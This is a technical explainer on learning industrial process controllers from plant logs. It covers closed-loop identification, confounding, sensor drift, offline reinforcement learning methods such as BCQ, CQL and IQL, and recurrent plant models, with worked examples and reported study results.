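| $\gamma$ | Model of $y_{t+1}$ | Best action under the model | Result on the real plant |
|---|---|---|---|
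| 0 (true) | $0.9y_t + 0.5u_t$ | $-1.8y_t$ | Deviation vanishes in one step |
| 0.5 | $0.5y_t$ | None, since actions have no effect | Depends on the action |
| 0.6 | $0.42y_t - 0.1u_t$ | $4.2y_t$ | Deviation triples at every step |
| 1 (rival) | $0.1y_t - 0.5u_t$ | $0.2y_t$ | Deviation never shrinks |

More data of the same kind wouldn't help. Even with random disturbances in the log, all these models make identical errors on every row, including rows the engineer sets aside for testing. The logged pairs of $y$ and $u$ all lie on one straight line, so any function with the right values on that line fits, and a neural network can represent more such functions than a linear model can.

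The case of $\gamma = 0.5$, where the model ignores the action, has occurred in practice. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes Luo and colleagues' experiments on two buildings. They had less than a year of data from a fixed, hard-coded controller, and many actions never changed during that period. Models trained on this log often ignored the actions and predicted from the state alone. Their prediction error was still low, but a controller cannot use such a model to compare the effects of different actions. Luo and colleagues ended up favouring the data that their own learned controller generated on the plant.

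### What separates the models

Suppose the heating also varies by a small amount $v_t$ unrelated to the temperature, so that $u_t = -0.8y_t + v_t$. The real plant then follows $0.5y_t + 0.5v_t$, while the rival model predicts $0.5y_t - 0.5v_t$, so the two now respond to $v_t$ in opposite directions.

These moves can be very small. If they are random and a tenth the size of the plant's own random disturbances, they raise the variance of the temperature by only 0.25%. After 10,000 steps, the standard error on the effect of heating is about 0.1, which is enough to tell +0.5 from −0.5. At one step every 30 seconds, that takes three and a half days. (The calculation assumes that the disturbances are independent from one step to the next.)

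Several ordinary events do the same job:

- **A setpoint change.** Raising the setpoint by one degree makes the controller add 0.8 units of heat. From a steady start, the real temperature rises by 0.4 degrees in the next step, while the rival model predicts a fall of 0.4.
- **A known disturbance to the actuator.** A recorded dip in steam pressure, for instance, may reduce the heating independently of the temperature. A disturbance that only pushes the temperature doesn't help here, because the controller responds with $-0.8y_t$ as always.
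- **A change of controller settings.** If the controller switches to $u_t = -0.4y_t$, 70% of a deviation remains after one step on the real plant, against 30% under the rival model. Pelckmans shows that two different settings are enough to identify this kind of plant.

Real logs contain some of this variation. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection* (2026), data historians store repeated changes between operating conditions, carried out by different operators or under different controller tunings.

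A long delay can also help. If the heating takes an extra step to act, its effect depends on an older temperature reading, which the model can distinguish from the latest one. Shardt and Huang prove that the model's parameters cannot be determined from routine data if the controller is purely proportional and there is no extra delay. Their later paper, *Minimal Required Excitation for Closed-Loop Identification*, reports that data with a constant setpoint are usable only if the delay is long enough or the sampling fast enough.

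In control engineering, *closed-loop identification* means building a model of a plant from data recorded while a feedback controller was running. A central difficulty, as *Small Noise Analysis of Non-Parametric Closed-Loop Identification* (2024) explains, is that unmeasured disturbances and sensor noise feed back into the actions, which makes their effects hard to separate from the plant's own response. Pelckmans describes three approaches. The direct approach fits the plant model as if there were no feedback. The indirect approach first models the whole loop's response to the setpoint, then uses the known control rule to work back to the plant. The joint approach treats actions and measurements together as outputs of a larger system. All three need the same conditions on the data, so none of them would work on a log like the one above.

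A plant model can be estimated from data recorded under feedback. *Identification of processes in closed loop* (Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström, 1977) showed that the direct approach gives correct estimates in a number of feedback cases, and that the most informative experiment may even require feedback. Estimation becomes a problem when only the feedback moves the actuator.

The usual measure of whether a signal moves enough is *persistent excitation*. By the definition in MIT OpenCourseWare's *System Identification, Estimation, and Learning, Lecture Notes No. 17* (2006), a signal $u$ is persistently exciting of order $n$ if no weighted sum

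$$m_1u_{t-1} + m_2u_{t-2} + \dots + m_nu_{t-n}$$

is always zero, unless all the weights are zero. An equivalent test builds an $n \times n$ matrix from the average products of $u$ with delayed copies of itself, and checks that the matrix is invertible. A constant signal has order 1, because the difference between successive values is always zero. A sine wave has order 2. In an experiment without feedback, the order should be at least the number of parameters in the plant model.

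This test can mislead on data from a running loop. In the heating example, random disturbances make $u$ persistently exciting of every order, yet the log can't determine even two parameters. The signal from outside the loop, such as the setpoint or the test moves, has to be persistently exciting and independent of the disturbances.

### When operators know more than the log

An automatic controller reacts to signals that the log records, but operators also react to things it doesn't record, such as what they see, hear or learn from colleagues. This can make a helpful action look harmful in the log.

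Imagine a coal-fired boiler whose operators can send extra hot air to the mill that grinds the coal. The air raises efficiency, especially when the coal is wet. The operators can see wet coal on the conveyor, but the log has no column for it. Half of all hours have wet coal, and the operators use extra air in 90% of those hours and in 10% of the dry ones. With invented efficiencies, the log looks like this:

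| | Dry coal | Wet coal | Average in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal air | 93% | 88% | 92.5% |
| Extra hot air | 94% | 90% | 90.4% |

Extra air helps with either kind of coal, by 1.5 points on average, but in the log it appears to cause a loss of 2.1 points. A controller trained on this log would learn to avoid extra air.

Statisticians call this *confounding*, and the unrecorded moisture an *unmeasured confounder*. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) formalizes the problem, in which the past decision-maker knew something that influenced both the action and the result, while the learner has only the recorded situation, action and result. The learner then generally cannot determine the action's true effect without further assumptions or information. Most work on offline learning assumes that no such confounder exists. *Reinforcement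 Learning with Continuous Actions Under Unmeasured Confounding* (2025) notes that nobody can verify this assumption from the log, and it often fails in practice.

A wider variety of actions doesn't solve the problem either, since the boiler log already has plenty of hours with and without extra air. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) treats confounding as a separate issue from coverage, and finds that conservative Q-learning, a popular method that is cautious about actions rare in the log, doesn't handle confounding. It would help to record the moisture, or to decide on the extra air by coin toss for a while so that wet and dry hours are equally common under both settings. The small independent moves in the heating example work for the same reason.

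Real boilers have this problem in a more complicated form. *DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) learned combustion control from the logs of Chinese coal plants, where operators relied heavily on experience and their decision rules were unknown. Heat and pressure also kept sensors from fully measuring some parts of the process. The model's inputs included the coal's chemical properties and the outside temperature, which removes two likely confounders as long as the coal analysis matches the coal burning at that moment.

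Better records of the operators' own behaviour might help too. *Managing the unexpected* (2025), which tries to predict whether control-room operators will respond correctly to alarms, says that little research has used historian data on how operators interact with the system. It suggests that part of the reason may be how historians record such data and what they were built for.

Automatic controllers cause a milder version of the same error when disturbances are unmeasured and last for many steps. The controller's actions are then correlated with the disturbance, and Lippi warns that a neural network learns to reproduce the disturbance's effects as well as the plant's. In the heating example, a long cold spell would make temperature deviations look more persistent than they are.

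### Changes in the plant and its instruments

The same logged values can mean different things in different years. Luo and colleagues compared the temperature sensor at a chiller's outlet with one in the shared pipe downstream. The two should agree almost exactly when only one chiller runs, but they didn't always, and the chiller's readings jumped after a recalibration. Mineral scale, dirt and corrosion also reduced the chillers' performance over months to years, and a cleaning restored efficiency at once. The software that turned the learned controller's actions into equipment commands changed several times during the experiments.

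Sensor drift is especially hard to spot in a control loop. If a temperature sensor gradually begins to read too high, the controller holds the reading at the setpoint while the true temperature falls. The log shows a steady temperature and a slow reduction in heating. A heater that gradually became more effective would leave the same record, so telling the two apart requires a second sensor or a maintenance report.

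Using a longer log is therefore a compromise, because ten years of data include more setpoint changes and unusual weather than one year, but also more repairs, feedstock changes and equipment replacements.

Historians also discard detail. They normally store averages over fixed intervals, as Ziletti notes, and many save a new value only when the signal has moved by more than a set amount. If a valve moves and the temperature responds 20 seconds later, a one-minute average can put both in the same row and hide which came first. A storage threshold of half a degree removes a test signal of a tenth of a degree, which may have been the most useful part of the data. If someone later exports the data at one-second intervals, the software may fill the gaps with straight lines, which a model will predict with misleading accuracy.

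Operating logs mostly lack dangerous situations. Drawing on years of applying offline learning, Gao, Tu and colleagues (2025) observe in *NeoRL-2* that operating policies respect safety limits, so their logs may contain no unsafe behaviour at all. The learner has to find a better and safer policy without having seen an unsafe one. Where a log does include a near-failure, an interlock may have overridden the controller. In that case the equipment did not follow the recorded command, and engineers need the measured valve position for those rows.

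### Checks before learning

Engineers can begin by comparing readings that are physically related, such as the two chiller temperatures or the flows into and out of a tank. A growing mismatch shows that a sensor has drifted, but not which one. Engineers can often identify the faulty sensor from maintenance and calibration dates.

The next step is to split the log wherever the plant changed. Shardt and Huang do this without a plant model. They add up the movement in the output and in the input, and track the logarithm of the ratio between the two totals. On a heated tank under automatic temperature control, they changed a drain valve and the water level to create four operating conditions, and the method found all four. It detected each change with some delay, and it can't distinguish a failing sensor from a fouled heat exchanger. Splitting has to come first because data that mix several plant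 conditions can look more informative than they are.

Within each part, a simple regression on recent process measurements, with setpoints left out, shows how much of the variation in each action those measurements explain. In the heating example they explain all of it, and no algorithm can recover the effect of heating from such a log. Estimating that effect requires new data, for example from a few days of small test moves. Any unexplained variation may come from setpoint changes and tests, which help in estimating the action's effect, or from operators reacting to something unrecorded, which confounds the estimate. The regression can't distinguish these sources, though shift notes and conversations with the operators sometimes show which was responsible.

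Shardt and Huang also calculate a data quality index for each part, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix that a least-squares fit has to invert. Engineers often accept values below 10,000. The index is infinite for the original heating log and about 360 with the small test moves. But the threshold is lenient. Test moves only 2% the size of the disturbances would barely pass, and after 10,000 steps the standard error on the effect of heating would be about 0.5, as large as the effect itself.

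The heated tank also shows that a good index means a fit is numerically possible but does not guarantee that it is accurate. All four parts had good indices, below 30, and Shardt and Huang judged the fitted models close to those from separate step tests. For the last part, however, their published parameters imply that a unit of steam has an eventual effect of about 0.3, compared with 1.4 in the step test.

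A quick trial model allows a more direct check. Luo and colleagues wrote "unit tests" that changed one action at a time and compared the predicted effect with the one they expected from experts and past data. One test moved a chiller setpoint half a degree up or down from 42 °F and looked at the predicted change in energy use. Such tests catch models that ignore an action or get the direction of its effect wrong, even when their prediction error is low, but they only cover effects that somebody already understands.

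Engineers who want to learn from the log which variables affect a target such as quality or yield can first practice on simulated plants. Ziletti's generator produces plants that resemble their own, with known causes. Ziletti tried eight methods on 1,190 such plants. Plain correlation ranked a true direct cause first on 64% of them, but on 33% it ranked a consequence of the target first. When a weak signal, strong confounding and several other difficulties were combined, correlation was right on 16% of plants, compared with 13% for a random guess. Granger causality, which tests whether a variable's past values improve predictions of the target, did best under these conditions and was right on 48%.

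## Learning action values directly from the log

An engineer with a usable log can fit a model of the plant and use it to find a controller. Value-based methods work without a model. They estimate from the log how much reward each action eventually brings, and the controller picks the action with the highest estimate. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Control of Complex Chemical Processes* gives two reasons for avoiding a model on chemical plants: building one takes a lot of time and effort, and the narrow range of conditions in historical data may bias it, though that narrow range also causes problems when estimating action values.

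### Action values and fitted Q-iteration

The *action value* $Q(s,a)$ is the expected discounted return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following some policy afterwards. For the best possible policy, it satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

Here $r$ is the next reward and $s'$ is the next state. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in $s'$. The equation needs no plant model, because each row of the log already records the reward and state that followed the action.

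*Neural fitted Q-iteration*, which Martin Riedmiller published in 2005, turns the equation into a procedure:

1. Start with a function $Q_0$ that is zero for every state and action.
2. For each logged transition, calculate the target $y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_k(s',a')$.
3. Train a neural network $Q_{k+1}$ to predict these targets from the state and the action.
4. Recalculate the targets with the new network, and repeat.

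In the first round the targets are the logged rewards. In the second they also include the best reward one step later, and after $k$ rounds the values cover the next $k$ rewards. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) note in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* that convergence is not guaranteed with neural networks.

The maximum in step 2 is easy to find when there are only a few actions, but difficult when an action can be, for example, any valve opening between 0 and 100%. Many later methods therefore train another network, the *actor*, to output the action with the highest value. The network that estimates the values is then called the *critic*.

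Neural fitted Q-iteration found the optimal policy for the BurnSim turbine, but it was trained on data from systematic exploration. According to *Comparing Model-free and Model-based Algorithms for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Swazinna, Udluft and colleagues, 2022), early methods of this kind generally assumed such data, usually from uniformly random actions. Some researchers also collected more data from the real system between rounds. With a fixed log from normal operation, taking the maximum in step 2 becomes dangerous.

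### How one wrong guess spreads

Suppose a controller can hold a burner's setting or raise it, and either action leaves the plant in the same state. Holding earns a reward of 1 and raising would earn −5, but the log contains only holding. With $\gamma = 0.9$, holding forever is worth 10.

The network still returns a number for raising. Suppose it extrapolates badly and, after every round of training, rates raising 2 points above holding. In the first round the target for holding is just the reward of 1. From the second round on, it is 1 plus 0.9 times the value of *raising*, since that looks like the best next action:

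| Round | Correct value of holding | Estimate for holding | Estimate for raising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 3.7 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 17.5 | 19.5 |
| 50 | 9.9 | 27.8 | 29.8 |
| Limit | 10 | 28 | 30 |

An error of 2 in the value of an untried action has led to an error of 18 in the value of the only action in the log. The resulting controller raises the setting at every step, and the true value of doing so is −50.

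Extrapolation can also produce a proportional error, which is worse than a fixed offset. If the network's estimate for raising is 20% higher than its estimate for holding, each round multiplies the estimate by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 before adding the reward, and the values grow without limit.

The engineer can't detect these overestimates by checking them against the log. At the limit, the estimate for holding equals its target exactly (28 = 1 + 0.9 × 30), so the fitting error is zero on every row, including rows set aside for testing. On a live plant, one trial would be enough to change the controller's choice. It would raise the setting, receive −5, and compute a new target for raising of −5 + 0.9 × 30 = 22. Because 22 is below 28, it would go back to holding, and over further rounds the estimates would fall to their true values. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that overestimates can even help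 an online learner, because they lead it to try actions it knows little about.

### The experiments that exposed the problem

Fujimoto and colleagues named this failure *extrapolation error* and demonstrated it on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They used a standard actor-critic method called DDPG and compared a learner that never acted with the *behavioural* agent that produced its data. There were three data sets:

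- **Final buffer.** All one million steps that an agent experienced during its own training, with a lot of random noise added to its actions so that the data would be diverse.
- **Concurrent.** Two agents trained side by side with the same algorithm on the same data, but only one of them chose the actions.
- **Imitation.** One million steps from an agent that was already fully trained.

The offline learner did much worse than the behavioural agent on all three data sets. The concurrent result is the most striking because there was a large gap in every trial, even though the two agents differed only in their starting networks and in which of them acted. With the expert data, the learner soon chose actions that the expert never took, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn. Its value estimates were unstable even with the diverse data set.

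Action values learned from the log can be wrong for reasons besides missing data. If the plant behaves randomly, a few logged outcomes may misrepresent what an action usually does. Training also gives most weight to the situations most common in the log, which may be rare under the new controller. Engineers can reweight the rows to reduce that mismatch, but reweighting can't help with actions that don't appear in the log.

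Hopper has continuous actions, which no log can cover completely, but the failure also occurs when only a few actions are possible. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested standard methods on Atari games, using a log from a single policy for each game, and the methods did worse than the policy that produced the log.

### Four repairs

**Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ)** is the repair that Fujimoto and colleagues proposed. In its simplest form, it takes the maximum only over actions that the log contains for the next state:

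$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'\,:\,(s',a')\in\mathcal{D}} Q(s',a')$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the log. In the burner example this leaves only holding, and the value converges to the correct 10.

Real measurements almost never repeat exactly, so the practical version of BCQ trains a generative network to propose actions that resemble those logged in similar states. A further network may adjust each proposal by at most $\Phi$, and the controller picks the candidate with the highest value. BCQ imitates the log when it has one proposal and no adjustment, and becomes ordinary Q-learning when proposals and adjustments are unlimited. BCQ matched or beat the behaviour policy every time on the Hopper data and similar tasks. It also did much better than a demonstrator that took random actions 30% of the time and noisy actions otherwise.

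If BCQ's generative network proposes an action that the log doesn't support, the value estimate for that action may again be far too high.

**Conservative Q-learning (CQL)** leaves the choice of actions open and changes the values. Its critic minimises

$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}[Q(s,a)]\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\right]$$

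The last term is the usual fit to the targets. The term before it pushes down the values of actions that the new policy $\pi$ would choose and pushes up those of the logged actions. In the burner example, CQL works once it has lowered the value of raising, relative to that of holding, by more than 2 points. The method needs a well-chosen $\alpha$, because overestimates remain if it is too low and the controller takes only logged actions if it is too high. CQL also marks down good unlogged actions along with bad ones, since it can't distinguish between them.

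**TD3+BC** adds a penalty to the actor of an existing method, TD3:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\lambda\, Q(s,\pi(s)) - (\pi(s)-a)^2\right]$$

The actor should choose actions with a high value but stay close to the logged action $a$, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. This is much simpler than BCQ because it needs no model of the behaviour policy. Its weakness is that it measures safety by distance from individual logged actions. If operators respond to some upset either by cutting the feed 10% or by raising it 10%, the penalty alone is lowest when the feed is left unchanged, which no operator tried.

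**Implicit Q-learning (IQL)** never asks for the value of an unlogged action. It learns a separate function $V(s)$ for how good a state is, by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[w\,(Q(s,a)-V(s))^2\right], \qquad w = \begin{cases}\tau & \text{if } Q(s,a) > V(s)\\ 1-\tau & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

and then uses $r + \gamma V(s')$ as the target for $Q$. At $\tau = 0.5$, $V$ is the average value of the logged actions. A higher $\tau$ moves it towards the best of them. If half the logged actions in some state are worth 0 and half are worth 10, then $V$ is 5 at $\tau = 0.5$ and 9 at $\tau = 0.9$. Finally, IQL trains the policy to imitate the logged actions, giving each one the weight $e^{\beta(Q-V)}$, so that better actions count for more.

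IQL therefore needs good actions to be reasonably common in the log. If only one logged action in ten is worth 10 and the rest are worth 0, $V$ at $\tau = 0.9$ is only 5. Training uses only logged actions, but the finished policy is a network that interpolates, so it may still output an action that the log doesn't contain.

Swazinna and colleagues found that the simpler constraints did better on the Industrial Benchmark, but constraints of this kind cannot repair every fault in a log. In the heating example, the controller always followed one fixed rule, so the log has no evidence of the value of any other action, and a cautious method can at best reproduce that rule. In the boiler example, extra hot air was common in the log but looked harmful only because operators used it with wet coal. All four methods would still learn to avoid it.

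Delays cause a further problem. In the Industrial Benchmark, raising gain increases consumption, but the increase doesn't appear in the consumption reading for several steps. If the state consists only of the latest readings, $Q(s',a')$ can't account for the pending increase, and the critic will later attribute it to whatever the controller is doing when it appears. The usual remedy is to include recent history in the state.

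### Tests on a simulated polymer reactor

Recent process-control studies have used these methods for start-ups and for changes from one product grade to another, which still depend heavily on operators. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (Durkin, Stolte and colleagues, 2025) tests them on a simulated reactor that makes a polymer and can overheat uncontrollably at about 365 K. The controller adjusts the coolant temperature and the feed of initiator, the chemical that starts the reaction. It receives measurements of the temperature and two concentrations, but not of the amounts of initiator and radicals in the reactor.

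The log for each of three tasks came from 100 runs of 100 hours under PI control, with a different random tuning in each run. Scores run from 0 for the worst logged run to 100 for the best:

| Task | Logged PI runs | Imitation of the log | Imitation with correction | IQL | IQL with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 39.4 | 41.2 | 66.2 | 98.6 | 96.7 |
| Grade change down | 52.6 | 72.6 | 80.8 | 89.0 | 90.4 |
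| Grade change up | 41.4 | 4.7 | 66.9 | 88.4 | 88.9 |
| Mean | 44.5 | 39.5 | 71.3 | 92.0 | 92.3 |

IQL clearly picked out the better behaviour in a mixed log, but its average of 92 is below the best PI run. An engineer who reused that run's tuning might well have matched or beaten IQL without any learning.

The "correction" in the table changes each action just before the plant receives it. A separate network $\hat{c}(s,a)$ predicts the cost, here the sum of the errors in temperature and polymer concentration, and the controller takes a small step downhill:

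$$a \leftarrow a - \eta\,\nabla_a \hat{c}(s,a)$$

Durkin and colleagues built this network so that its cost surface is always convex in the action, which keeps the correction from getting stuck in a merely local minimum. The restriction made its predictions less accurate than an ordinary network's, with an average error of 2.20 against 0.47, but it gave better control. The ordinary network's predictions depended mostly on the state and only weakly on the action, much like those of the models of commercial cooling systems that ignored the action altogether. For the coolant, the two networks often recommended moves in opposite directions.

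The correction greatly improved a poor controller but added little to a good one, although it raised IQL's worst start-up score from 72.7 to 81.1. Durkin and colleagues call it a safety layer, which seems too strong because the cost function counts only setpoint errors and nothing checks whether the log supports the corrected action. Too large a step $\eta$ can also make the reactor overshoot or become unstable, and it is unclear how to tune $\eta$ safely on a plant without a simulator.

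### HOFLON: values without the Bellman update

*HOFLON* (Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz, 2025) uses ordinary regression to fit the critic to the discounted sum of the rewards that followed each logged action. These sums can be computed because a start-up has an end, and using them avoids the repeated copying of values. The critic then estimates the discounted sum of rewards if the controller takes an action now and the old PI controllers carry on afterwards.

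In the burner example, this gives the correct value of 10 for holding. A network that rates raising 2 points higher would still put it at 12, though, and the controller would still choose it. HOFLON therefore also trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it. It reconstructs familiar combinations of state and action well and unfamiliar ones badly, so its error $\phi$ can serve as a warning. At each step, the controller solves

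$$\max_a\ \hat{Q}(s,a) - \lambda_1\,\phi(s,a) - \lambda_2\,\lVert a - a_{\text{previous}}\rVert^2$$

where the last term discourages abrupt moves. The search took about a quarter of a second on a laptop, and the reactor needs a decision only every 30 minutes.

On a start-up of nearly the same reactor, HOFLON earned an average reward of 13,044 over 100 runs, compared with 10,135 for the logged PI runs and 10,583 for IQL. The best logged run earned 12,327, according to *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection*, so reusing the best tuning would not have matched HOFLON's average. HOFLON can exceed the log because it chooses a new action at every step and so combines good moves from different runs.

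The comparison with IQL is less convincing. In this study, IQL learned $V$ directly from the logged returns, so an action could be rated as good because of a lucky run, and it used decision trees instead of neural networks. The more standard version in the convex-correction study came close to the best logged start-up. HOFLON's critic also received the initiator and radical concentrations, which a real plant would be unlikely to measure.

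The other test was a grade change on a simulated paper machine, from 64 g/m² paper with 7% ash to 102 g/m² paper with 17% ash. The controller had four inputs and no access to internal states. HOFLON tracked ash and moisture better than the PI controllers did, but tracked paper weight somewhat worse. Durkin and colleagues attribute this to the balance of terms in the objective, which they did not tune for each measurement.

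### What kept HOFLON close to the log

*Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection* took HOFLON apart to see what the autoencoder contributes. It also tried a Gaussian process as the critic, which makes the autoencoder unnecessary because it supplies its own uncertainty. The controller maximises

$$\mu(s,a) - \kappa\,\sigma(s,a) - \lambda_2\,\lVert a - a_{\text{previous}}\rVert^2$$

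where $\mu$ is the predicted return and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. Each version ran the reactor start-up 15 times, with five separately trained critics and three sequences of measurement noise. A reward below 6,000 counted as a failure:

| Critic | Protection against unfamiliar actions | Failures | Median reward | Lowest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | None | 4 of 15 | 13,020 | −2,782 |
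| Decision trees | Autoencoder, as published | 0 of 15 | 13,393 | 12,411 |
| Decision trees | Autoencoder, 10,000 times the weight | 0 of 15 | 13,372 | 13,013 |
| Gaussian process | None ($\kappa = 0$) | 13 of 15 | −261,594 | −261,752 |
| Gaussian process | $\kappa = 3$ | 0 of 15 | 13,464 | 13,398 |

The unprotected Gaussian process failed badly. It set the coolant to its upper limit of 400 K, although the coolant had stayed between 340 and 344 K in every logged run, and the reactor exceeded 550 K. That far from the data, the model predicts the average return of the whole log, regardless of what coolant at 400 K would do. This critic never used a Bellman update, so the failures came entirely from choosing the maximum of a fitted function.

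In a typical start-up state, the autoencoder's published penalty varied by at most 0.024 reward units across all possible actions, while the critic's estimate varied by 247. The penalty could therefore hardly ever outweigh a difference in the critic's estimates. But decision trees give exactly the same value to whole groups of actions, and among these tied actions the penalty favored the more familiar one. That was enough to prevent the failures here, but it depends on the flat steps in this type of critic's estimates. When the same penalty was applied to a Gaussian process with a different *kernel*, the function that sets how smoothly predictions vary, all 15 runs failed.

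The choice of kernel mattered a great deal, even between two kernels that predicted held-out data equally well, each explaining about 98% of the variation in returns. With one kernel, no run failed at any tested $\kappa$ from 0.5 upwards. The other needed $\kappa = 3$ to stay within the logged conditions, and even then the reactor settled 2 K too hot. Accuracy on logged data is therefore a poor guide to which critic is safe to maximise.

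With a well-calibrated model and a $\kappa$ of 3, the true return of an action fixed in advance would be above $\mu - 3\sigma$ with a probability of 99.87%. That figure does not apply to the action the controller selects, because the controller searches through several hundred to find the most promising. The study also chose $\kappa$ on the same three noise sequences that it used for the results. It always started from the same state and did not vary the plant or add other disturbances.

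All of these reactor studies used an unusually informative log. A hundred start-ups, each with a different controller tuning, contain far more variation than a plant would record with one controller and fixed tuning.

### Controllers on real plants

A few cases involve real equipment. Bloor and colleagues describe a temperature controller for an industrial dividing-wall column, a distillation column with an internal wall that lets it separate several products in one shell. Its developers trained it on the plant's operating history and then continued training on the column itself.

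The method was Cal-QL, a variant of conservative Q-learning that stops pushing a value down once it is below what the behaviour policy achieved. Without this limit, the old values can all be so low that almost any new action looks like an improvement during further training. The controller chose from a fixed list of actions, which suited a log of manual operation because operators tend to move in set steps. A recurrent network gave it a memory of past measurements. Bloor and colleagues report that the deployment succeeded, but they give no performance figures and do not separate the benefit of the historical data from that of the later training on the column.

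They also describe a controller for the acidity of an outdoor algae reactor. It first learned to imitate an existing PID controller from recorded runs, then kept learning on the reactor with daily updates, and eventually tracked its target better with less control effort. As with the column, the log provided a starting controller good enough to run, and the later improvement relied on new data from the plant.

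## Fitting a recurrent model of the plant

The alternative to learning action values directly is to learn a *system model*, a function that predicts the plant's next measurements from past measurements and actions. Engineers can compare its predictions with the logged measurements and can often reuse it when the objective changes. But the model's errors carry over to any controller optimized on it.

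### Why the latest readings are not enough

Identical sensor readings can be followed by different behavior, as with the delayed consumption in the Industrial Benchmark. A furnace wall may still be warming up while the gas temperature looks steady, and wear often builds up where there is no sensor. A Siemens patent by Dill, Udluft and Weichbrodt (2017), *Controlling a Turbine with a Recurrent Neural Network*, lists emissions, exhaust temperature, and the temperature and pressure of the outside air as typical sensor values for a gas turbine. None of these shows how hot or worn the metal is, so the patent treats the turbine's condition as a hidden state that the model has to infer.

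One remedy is to give the model a window of past readings. A long enough window contains the information needed to estimate the state, but Duell, Weichbrodt and colleagues note in *Recurrent Neural State Estimation in Domains with Long-Term Dependencies* that the number of variables usually makes such a window impractical. Thirty steps of the benchmark's six observed values make 180 inputs, and the same window for a plant with 200 sensors would need 6,000.

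A recurrent network instead keeps a short list of numbers, its *internal state*, and updates it at every step. Suppose emissions respond to the pilot setting two steps later. One neuron can store the current setting, and a second can store the first neuron's value from the previous step. The network then predicts the next emissions reading from the second neuron. The network learns what to store during training, and with enough neurons, its internal state can be used in place of the Markov state.

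Sonker, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control*, measured how much this helps a controller. They worked on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, which is a ring-shaped machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. They trained recurrent models on about 16,000 past experiments, then gave a controller the models' internal state as an extra input. These are the average returns in simulated tests of controlling the plasma's rotation, where values closer to zero are better:

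| What the controller receives | Average return |
|---|---|
| Latest readings | −383.2 |
| Last ten steps of readings and actions | −375.1 |
| Readings, with a recurrent memory trained on the reward | −361.8 |
| Latest readings and the elapsed time | −315.6 |
| Latest readings and the model's internal state | −298.5 |

Giving the controller the model's internal state worked better than having it learn a memory from the reward. Sonker and colleagues point out that predicting the next measurement gives the network something to learn from at every step. Giving the controller the elapsed time worked almost as well, though, and the difference between the last two rows is within the statistical error. Much of the benefit here may come from knowing which phase the experiment is in. The difference was clearer for electron temperature, where the score was −176.5 with the elapsed time and −148.6 with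 the internal state.

### The first training stage of the Recurrent Control Neural Network

In the plant-modelling stage of their 2007 network, Schaefer and colleagues describe one time step with three equations:

$$p_\tau = \begin{cases} A s_{\tau-1} + B x^d_\tau & \text{for } \tau \le t\\ A s_{\tau-1} + B x_\tau & \text{for } \tau > t\end{cases}$$

$$s_\tau = \tanh\left(p_\tau + D a^d_\tau + \theta\right), \qquad x_{\tau+1} = C s_\tau$$

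Here $t$ is the present, and $\tau$ runs from some steps before $t$ to some steps after it. A superscript $d$ marks values from the log. The matrix $A$ carries over the previous internal state $s_{\tau-1}$, $B$ adds the measurements and $D$ adds the action. The offset $\theta$ is constant, and tanh keeps every number in the state between −1 and 1. $C$ turns the state into a prediction of the next measurements. Because $p_\tau$ combines the previous state and the measurements before $D$ adds the action, the second training stage can use it as the controller's input.

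The network receives the measured values $x^d_\tau$ up to the present time $t$, and its own predictions $x_\tau$ after $t$. It still receives the logged actions for future steps, because they influence the plant but the network should not learn to predict them.

Training adjusts $A$, $B$, $C$, $D$ and $\theta$ to minimise the squared error over all steps and all starting points in the log:

$$\sum_t \sum_\tau \lVert x_\tau - x^d_\tau \rVert^2$$

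The network uses the same matrices at every step, which keeps the number of parameters small. Training unfolds the network into a chain of copies, one per time step, and passes the error backwards along it. For the mountain car, Schaefer and colleagues used ten past steps and 300 future steps, or 50 future steps in the simplified version. They chose these horizons so that the network would be trained on at least one example of the car reaching the top.

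### Training over many future steps

Siemens researchers call this training on long forecasts *overshooting*. Ordinary one-step fitting always gives the model the true current reading and scores only its prediction of the next one. If a temperature moves by 0.1 degrees per step, a model that repeats the last reading is wrong by 0.1 degrees, even though it doesn't account for heating. If the temperature keeps moving in the same direction for 50 steps, the error grows to 5 degrees, so overshooting penalizes the model much more.

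Sensor noise also makes one-step fitting misleading. Suppose a temperature deviation shrinks by 5% per step, and the noise has a tenth of the variance of the true signal. A one-step model without memory will estimate a factor of 0.86 instead of 0.95, because part of each reading is noise that does not persist. This factor is best for predicting the next reading, but applying it repeatedly makes the predicted deviation shrink too fast. After ten steps the model predicts that 23% of the measured deviation remains, whereas the best forecast from a single noisy reading would be 54%. The model also underestimates how long the effect of a change in heating lasts.

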